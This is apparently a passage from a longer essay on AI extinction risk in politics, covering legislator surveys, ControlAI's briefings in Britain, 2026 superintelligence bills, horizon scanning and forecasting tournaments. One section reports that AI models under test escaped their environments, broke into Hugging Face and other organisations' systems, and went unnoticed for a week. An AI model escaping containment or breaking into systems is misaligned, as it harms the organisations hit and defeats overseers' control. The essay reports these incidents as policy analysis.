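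Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI systems when it came to power in 2024. More than two years later, it had still not introduced a bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Ministers postponed dealing with the danger indefinitely, though they did not ridicule it.

### What surveys can and can't show

Speeches by presidents and ministers are weak evidence of what ordinary politicians think. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues asked elected county, city and township officials the same questions before and after ChatGPT came out, surveying 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

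| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who wanted this | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who wanted this | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

An 18-point rise in support for regulation is far more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. But the second survey took place around the time of the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, so it can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from that of expert warnings.

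The survey also doesn't show that officials had come to fear extinction. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83 percent) and misinformation (69 percent), and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They had become much more worried about AI in general, which might make them more willing to listen to a warning about catastrophe.

The broadest measure of Congress's views is an informal review by an AI safety enthusiast, who used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the statements for how seriously each member took human-level AI and the risk to humanity. About 20 members appeared to take human-level AI seriously, and several of those were mainly worried about losing a race with China. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

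These scores are rough because a model's judgement of how worried someone sounds can vary from one reading to the next, although the reviewer checked many of the quotations and found few errors. Public statements also don't show whether a member thinks the danger absurd or is privately worried and afraid of looking foolish. Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the members who had spoken up, used reasoning close to the cost-loss rule when he said that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction was too much to ignore.

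### Asking politicians to sign the word "extinction"

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, tested whether British politicians would express such worries in public. It began briefing them in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez (2025) led most of the early meetings and describes them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. More than 80% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and their few staff had little time to research it. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

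She found it unhelpful to start by saying that AI might cause human extinction, because she lacked the authority to make the claim convincing, so she handed politicians the 2023 statement and its list of signatories. She describes them scanning the names and sometimes remarking that Bill Gates was there. She relied on the signatories' reputations, as Szilard had relied on Einstein's in 1939.

ControlAI then asked each politician to support a short statement that included the word "extinction". Of the first 70 or so politicians, 1 in 3 put their names to it, although staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would.

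The number is impressive but easy to read too much into, because the politicians who accepted a meeting were not a random sample. If, for example, 700 had been invited and only the 70 most interested had accepted, the 23 or so who signed would be 1 in 30 of those invited. Signing also committed them to less than it seems to, since a politician could sign without believing that extinction was likely. The statement said that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads had called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then said that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

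Signing a statement on extinction from AI still took some courage. Before ControlAI's campaign began, only one serving legislator anywhere, the California congressman Ted Lieu, had signed one, according to lgonza, a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and a co-author. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, between 6 and 7 percent of the members of its two houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

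The same two writers compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians. But the writers declare a conflict of interest, and the campaigns asked for very different things. In the mid-2000s, Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion calling for a climate law, and the law passed.

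### Thresholds

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that the first few supporters were the hardest to find. After about ten, support grew steadily with the number of briefings. Once there were 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of growth in 1978. He supposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. If *F(n)* is the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower, the crowd grows from one round to the next according to

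number acting next = *F*(number acting now).

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, the person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is removed, the first person still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so no one joins.

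The two groups hold almost identical views, with an average threshold of 49.5 in the first and about 50 in the second. Someone who saw only the result would conclude that the first group cared passionately and the second contained one eccentric.

If politicians behave like this, silence in a legislature is poor evidence of what its members think. The staffers who told García Martínez that nobody would sign may have judged correctly that almost nobody wanted to sign first. In this model, ridicule can also keep many people silent by deterring only a few, if those few would have spoken up early.

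The published totals only partly fit a take-off in support. A one-third success rate over 70 briefings implies about two dozen supporters by mid-May 2025, or roughly four a month. ControlAI had passed 100 by December, gaining about 11 a month from May. García Martínez gave at most 70 more introductory briefings between May and the following February, so some of the 76 or so new supporters probably signed without one. Growth then slowed to about five a month up to May 2026. The slowdown means that the campaign had not started a cascade that would bring in most of Parliament. It doesn't refute Granovetter's model, because a crowd in that model can also stall when everyone left has a high threshold.

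Other things also changed in the second half of 2025. ControlAI's supporters among the public sent more emails to their MPs, AI systems improved, and García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes made some politicians doubt that existing laws were adequate. To test the threshold explanation, ControlAI could show the list of politicians who have already signed to a randomly chosen half of the politicians it briefs, and see whether that half signs more often than the rest.

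### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), these models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Meta reported a similar incident.

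These break-ins were new evidence as well as bad publicity. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) says the OpenAI agent was reportedly outside its test area for a week before the company noticed. This is a good reason to doubt a company's assurance that it can control a more capable system. But the incidents killed nobody, and they don't show that an AI system could defeat a government. Attention was patchy at first. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who supports ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed she couldn't believe how far she had to scroll through her news to find the story.

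On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban it in the United States. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office gave the summer's incidents as the reason for the bill. The American bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve offending companies.

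The bills define superintelligence differently. Sobel's covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. This describes the feared outcome well, but inspectors would struggle to prove that a system met the definition if it had not yet done any harm. The American bill covers systems that could disempower humanity and, according to its summary, systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second criterion is easier to test, but it might cover systems already on sale, depending on how a court read "broad".

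Neither bill had much chance of passing. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) noted that the Republican Congress had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Bills like Sobel's, which individual MPs introduce without government support, rarely become law. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The government also rejected a proposal for an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, but it did not treat the subject as a joke.

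Trump's position was more mixed than his speeches suggest. In June he signed an order setting up a voluntary process for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September, Vance told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", a very different message from his speech in Paris. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, quotes the remark in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as a sign of momentum for a ban. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety.

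Congress did little that month. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to draft legislation and advise Congress quickly whenever an AI system goes wrong.

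By early December members had put forward three detailed proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, let officials limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and require humans to keep overseeing AI research. Hashim and colleagues object that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in this field.

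The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they would normally need to end debate in the Senate, and further from the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto. Trump might sign a weaker bill. His administration has set a deadline for part of the voluntary accord, giving the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

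### Why lawmakers changed their minds

Expert endorsement made it respectable to discuss extinction. ControlAI used the 2023 statement as one of the main tools in its briefings, and the tone changed quickly after the statement was published. But Hinton, Bengio and the others were still giving the same warnings in 2025, when governments retreated. Endorsement seems to make lawmakers listen to a warning without determining what governments do about it.

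The incidents of 2026 fit the timing of the bills better. In early September ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they asked for faster action on AI bills. But the break-ins were not the only source of the proposals. In March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack was disclosed, Sobel proposed an amendment that would have let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. As with the comet that hit Jupiter in 1994, an organised group already had a plan when the event occurred. The US bills have different authors and arrived within weeks, which suggests the incidents mattered even where ControlAI had less influence.

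Personal experience of AI could make a politician more or less worried about its risks. ChatGPT may have caused much of the rise in local officials' support for regulation between 2022 and 2023. But a politician who uses it only for recipes or speeches may struggle to believe that anything related to it could be dangerous. García Martínez thinks seeing one robot do a backflip conveys more than a polished argument, though a backflip is not evidence about extinction.

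Public concern about AI gave politicians a reason to act, but most of it was not about extinction. In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which people dislike because of their demand for power and water. One new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, campaigned against a data centre in his district and also called for a pause in AI development, which voters could support out of fear of either extinction or higher electricity bills.

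In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk were the least likely to do so in every demographic group. The researchers argue that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives. The study predates the events of 2026, and its aim was to find a message that would mobilise the public. ControlAI was talking to politicians one at a time for up to 45 minutes, and a warning that fails as an advertisement may still work in a meeting of that length.

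Lobbying explains some of the delay. lgonza and their co-author counted 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the count doesn't include what was said, but a minister who hears mainly from companies will hear more about growth than about catastrophic risk.

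In the American elections, industry money supported both advocates and opponents of stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, which wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but the comparison means little because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

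Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). But he had a bill to promote, and Democrats were also winning that night in places where AI was not the main issue. The defeats show that AI money couldn't buy a close race in a bad year for Republicans, but not that voters wanted to ban superintelligence.

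The timing suggests that several causes combined. Respected signatories made it safer to raise the subject, a small group of campaigners prepared proposals, and the break-ins gave politicians a reason to take up those proposals when voters already distrusted the industry. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because all were present in autumn 2026.

### The case against all this attention

Many critics think the risk of extinction has received too much attention. They say the argument for it is a chain of guesses about machines that nobody has built, while existing AI systems already spread falsehoods, reproduce prejudice and threaten jobs. They point out that the people who talk about extinction include the heads of AI companies, and that such talk makes their products sound powerful, which can attract investors. A licensing system like the one Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023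 could also favour large companies, because small competitors may not be able to afford the lawyers. Ministers who spend time on superintelligence also have less time for everything else. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, signed an open letter complaining that the summit marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affected most.

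*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, gives these critics some support. Only 3 percent mentioned existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI, fewer than mentioned malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) or misinformation (9 percent). About 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

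Another 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, which is close to what Bostrom had in mind. But in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such a probability treats researchers as if they could see the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. Their own survey had a response rate of under 8 percent and took place two years before the break-ins. The two results are compatible in any case, since someone can think there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation because it is happening now. Under the cost-loss rule, the 5 percent estimate would be the relevant figure.

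The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry is true of some companies at some times. Anthropic's support for Public First, for example, could bring it rules that favor it over its rivals. But the charge doesn't explain why Hinton left Google to speak freely, or why employees were willing, according to García Martínez, to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Investors in AI also spent tens of millions of dollars to elect people who would regulate it lightly. If talk of extinction were simply good for business, those investors should have welcomed politicians who believed it.

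In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

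This is good evidence against one version of the claim, since people do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry that extinction uses up. But critics are often talking about time and money, and a parliamentary committee does have a fixed number of hours. A study in which people read headlines for a few minutes can't show what a minister neglects after a year of summits.

The laws that legislators passed are a better guide to their views, and they mostly concern present harms. In 2023, when the extinction statement was getting the most attention, American state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14 of them. Their subjects included police use of AI, privacy, pornography and faked political advertisements, according to Hatz and colleagues. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images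 published without consent, including AI fakes. By December 2026 it had passed no comparable law on superintelligence.

A better example for the critics is Britain, where the government renamed its AI institute in 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias. But ministers cited crime and national security as reasons for the change, and said little about extinction.

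## How horizon scanning and forecasting work, and how accurate they are

After hearing Geoffrey Hinton and his critics, a minister still has to decide which warnings to examine and how likely each danger is. Horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of developments that could matter to policy, helps with the first decision by producing a short list of subjects. Forecasters help with the second by estimating the probability of events. Either method can lead officials to examine a strange idea they might otherwise have laughed at, but it is only worth using if its results are better than guesswork.

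### One scan from start to finish

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, by Kemp, Adam and colleagues, describes every step of a search for new issues in biological engineering. Six organisers recruited 38 people from six continents, about half of whom had taken part in an earlier scan in 2017. Each participant submitted two to five issues that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large effect. The organisers would accept a narrow issue, such as a particular new rule on genetically modified crops, but not a general topic such as "gain of function" research, which gives microbes new abilities. After merging duplicates, they had 83 issues.

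The participants then had about three weeks to give every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000, combining its plausibility, novelty and impact. They scored anonymously and also noted whether they had heard of each issue before. Some people spread their scores widely and others bunch them together, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score:

z = (score − that person's average score) ÷ standard deviation of that person's scores

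The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores are spread. If someone's scores have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a score of 700 becomes 2, because it is two standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 200, the same score becomes 1.

The 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went forward, and the organisers assigned at least two "cynics" to research each one. In October 2019, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak until three others had. After each discussion, everyone scored the issue again anonymously, and the top 20 were published.

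The list groups the issues by when the participants expected them to matter most. The issues for the next five years included laboratories that run experiments for distant customers. These laboratories may never ask what an experiment is for, which could help someone develop a weapon. The issues more than ten years away included drugs that a government might use to make its population submissive. Many of the other issues were mainly opportunities, such as plants that clean polluted soil.

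Discussion changed the ranking a great deal. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussion was effective. It may have been, but the new ranking isn't necessarily better, and 13 of the original scorers were absent from the second vote.

The organisers also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Four of their nine proposals reached the final list, compared with 16 of the other 74. Chance alone would produce a result that good about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence that the role helps. But it is an easy way to reduce the giggle factor, because someone told to speculate risks less by raising an odd idea. Anonymous scoring similarly protects anyone who agrees with the idea.

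On average, 69 percent of the participants had already heard of each of the final issues. A horizon scan mostly brings together what specialists already know, though that information can still be new to ministers.

### How an average can bury a warning

Kemp and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score items anonymously over several rounds and receive feedback between rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. In an early trial, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the fifth questionnaire the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

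Anonymity prevents the most senior person from deciding the answer. But experts can converge because they have learned something or because they don't like being the odd one out, and the final numbers look the same in both cases. Harold Sackman complained in 1975 that Delphi gives people unjustified confidence in subjective judgements. Kemp and colleagues did not ask their participants to agree, partly to avoid pressure to conform.

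Averaging creates a different problem. In this invented example, five experts score three issues, and the two with the highest averages go forward.

| Issue | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules for modified crops | 600 | 650 | 550 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Laboratories for hire | 500 | 550 | 600 | 500 | 550 | 540 |
| A microbe that could destroy wheat harvests | 950 | 900 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 440 |

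The wheat microbe drops out, even though two of the five experts consider it by far the most important issue. Using the median, or middle score, would make this worse, because the microbe's median is only 150.

This is a mistake if A and B study the microbe and the others know little about it, because averaging then discards the best information on the panel. But averaging rightly reduces their influence if they have spent years promoting a pet theory. The organisers can't tell from the scores which is the case, so they need to hear the arguments. In the bioengineering scan, however, an issue with a low average in the first round never reached the discussion.

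One remedy would be to let each participant reserve a discussion for one issue, whatever its score. With 38 participants and ten minutes each, that would take a little over six hours, slightly less than the 41 discussions in the scan. If someone chose a baseless issue, the panel would lose only ten minutes.

A single score also can't distinguish a likely but minor issue from an unlikely but catastrophic one. The cost-loss rule requires separate estimates of probability and loss. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for separate scores but decided the extra work would bring little benefit. That was reasonable for choosing topics to discuss, but an official couldn't use the scores to decide what to spend.

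### What became of the issues

The longest-running series of scans covers threats to wildlife and opportunities to protect it. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the 15 issues from the first scan, in 2009. Five of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had gone on to have widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged.

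It is hard to find a baseline for judging the 11 successes out of 15. Some of the reviewers had also run the scan they were assessing. They looked at scientific papers and news stories, which are a better measure of attention than of harm. More importantly, the review covers only the issues that the panel chose. If 11 of every 15 rejected issues had also grown, the panel's choices would have been no better than random picks from the same list. It is also impossible to count the important issues that no one proposed.

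The bioengineering scan can be tested better, because its organisers published all the anonymous scores. In 2030, reviewers could check whether the 20 chosen issues had grown more than the 60 or so that the panel rejected. The reviewers should not know which issues the panel chose.

Other evidence on accuracy is thin. Kemp and colleagues cite a long-running Delphi study of health care that proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues, but they say the method is hard to evaluate because researchers apply it inconsistently. Their own list also differed substantially from the one in 2017, so an official who reads one scan is getting one panel's opinion. Kemp and colleagues say the lists differed because half of the participants were new, the organisers had widened the definition of bioengineering, and both the research and the world had changed.

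Panels also seem to be better at choosing subjects than at predicting when they will matter. The 2017 scan placed vaccine technologies that manufacturers could adapt quickly to a new disease among the issues more than ten years away. Covid-19 arrived within three years. The 2020 scan put pig organs for human patients in the same distant group, but in January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a man a heart from a genetically modified pig. He lived for about two months, so routine use may still be a long way off. Even so, a five-year risk register that relied on the 2017 scan's timing would have left out the vaccine technologies just before they were needed.

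### Spotting a danger and acting on it

Sometimes nobody foresees a disaster, and a broader horizon-scanning panel might have helped. Kemp and colleagues admit that theirs had too few people from industry, local communities and government. In other cases somebody did foresee the disaster, but nobody acted on the warning. Britain's Department of Health, for example, never assigned anyone the actions from Exercise Alice, and a better horizon scan would not have fixed that.

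Researchers also neglect their own priorities. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions considered highly relevant had few review articles written about them in ten years, including how to manage rivers and lakes and what conservation measures achieve. Review articles are a rough measure of effort, but the result fits the common experience that listing priorities is easier than changing what people work on.

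Some scans seem to lead to action. Kemp and colleagues credit one on Antarctica and the Southern Ocean with directing funding and policy. Sutherland and colleagues found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues in the 2009 scan and more involved in them. That could have happened without the scan, since microplastics, one of the issues, were in the newspapers by then.

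Governments could measure indefinite postponement more easily than they can measure missed dangers. For each listed issue, a department could record within a year whether it had decided to act, to wait for a particular sign or to do nothing, and why. Any issue left blank would count as postponed indefinitely. A written reason for doing nothing would show that officials had considered the danger, and someone could check that reason later.

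### How to score a probability

A minister can learn from a horizon scan that a danger deserves attention, but also needs a probability to apply the cost-loss rule. Forecasters can check their probabilities in two main ways once enough outcomes are known.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 events that she rates at 30 percent will happen. But a well-calibrated forecaster may not be very useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days can forecast a 30 percent chance of rain every morning and be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

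The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to a storm that comes and a 30 percent chance to a flood that doesn't. The two penalties are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.065. Someone who said 50 percent both times would score 0.25.

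The Brier score is much less helpful for rare disasters. Suppose a kind of accident happens in 1 of every 100 years. A forecaster who correctly gives it a 1 percent chance each year will average 0.0099, and one who always says it is impossible will average 0.0100. The scores are almost identical, but only the first forecast could justify an expensive precaution.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute made the largest attempt so far to estimate the probability of human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament involved 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future, and 89 experts, most of them specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Over four months they made predictions about dangers to humanity up to 2100.

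*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and finally showed everyone the forecasts and arguments of other groups. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

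Forecasters cannot be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. They also paid for persuasive arguments.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the last comes from Clancy. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

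| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts is large enough to change a decision. Clancy asks whether speeding up science is a good idea if science also helps terrorists engineer viruses. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepted the experts' forecasts and valued humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare would not want science to go faster. With the superforecasters' forecasts, only someone who put a very high value on the distant future would oppose faster science.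 Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they can't be proven wrong for decades. They note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

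Participants who commented on the announcement had simpler explanations. The debates took place in writing, and one participant recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Participants might have changed their views more if they had met in person, although a lively meeting can also persuade people of things that aren't true.

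The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider existential risk a top priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Some of the difference in the table may therefore reflect who agreed to take part.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on school and university exam questions, competition mathematics, reading long texts and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes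 a 9.7 percent chance, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. On that question alone, those forecasts would have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

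The experts' better record on AI does not show that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. They expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and this made their climate forecasts less accurate because progress was slower than either group expected. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million.

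Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend. Extending a trend misled Ehrlich over decades, but over two years people have less time to respond and change it.

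The participants who were most accurate on short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. The institute therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to judge whom to believe about the long term, as it had hoped to. Only 38 questions had answers so far, and many were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the questions that resolve in 2030 may be more revealing. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AI as versatile as a person exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

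### Should governments use a probability of extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

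A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does. There are no such events for extinction caused by AI. People have compared it to the extinction of animals and to the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say these comparisons are no help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can instead calculate a risk from a reliable theory, as with asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI.

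That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Both groups' written reasons resembled lay speculation about superintelligent machines. Estimates also depend on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, but nobody had tested this.

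Though people sometimes trust a forecaster's personal judgement because of a good record, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show who is good at estimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions about events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true chance. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she overstates every risk smaller than that. It would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score.

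This overstates the difficulty. The number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on better ways to forecast low probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they say that skill may not carry over from one subject to another. Nobody could write 1,000 questions about events that resemble human extinction, and a person who is good at predicting rare earthquakes may know nothing useful about AI.

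They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because researchers often enter the field believing that AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but people who think the technology is likely to kill everyone may also refuse to work on it, which would lower the estimates. And in the tournament's early results, both kinds of forecasters underestimated AI progress, though faster progress does not necessarily make extinction more likely.

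Forecasters can reply, as Price does, that doing nothing is also a choice and that the lack of similar past events is no evidence that the risk is low. If officials don't write down a number, they use words, which are often worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant odds of about 65 percent, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

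Numerical forecasts also help people find out why they disagree. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two broad outlooks. Some experts saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others saw it as an agent that might resist. The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety. Only a tenth of those he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

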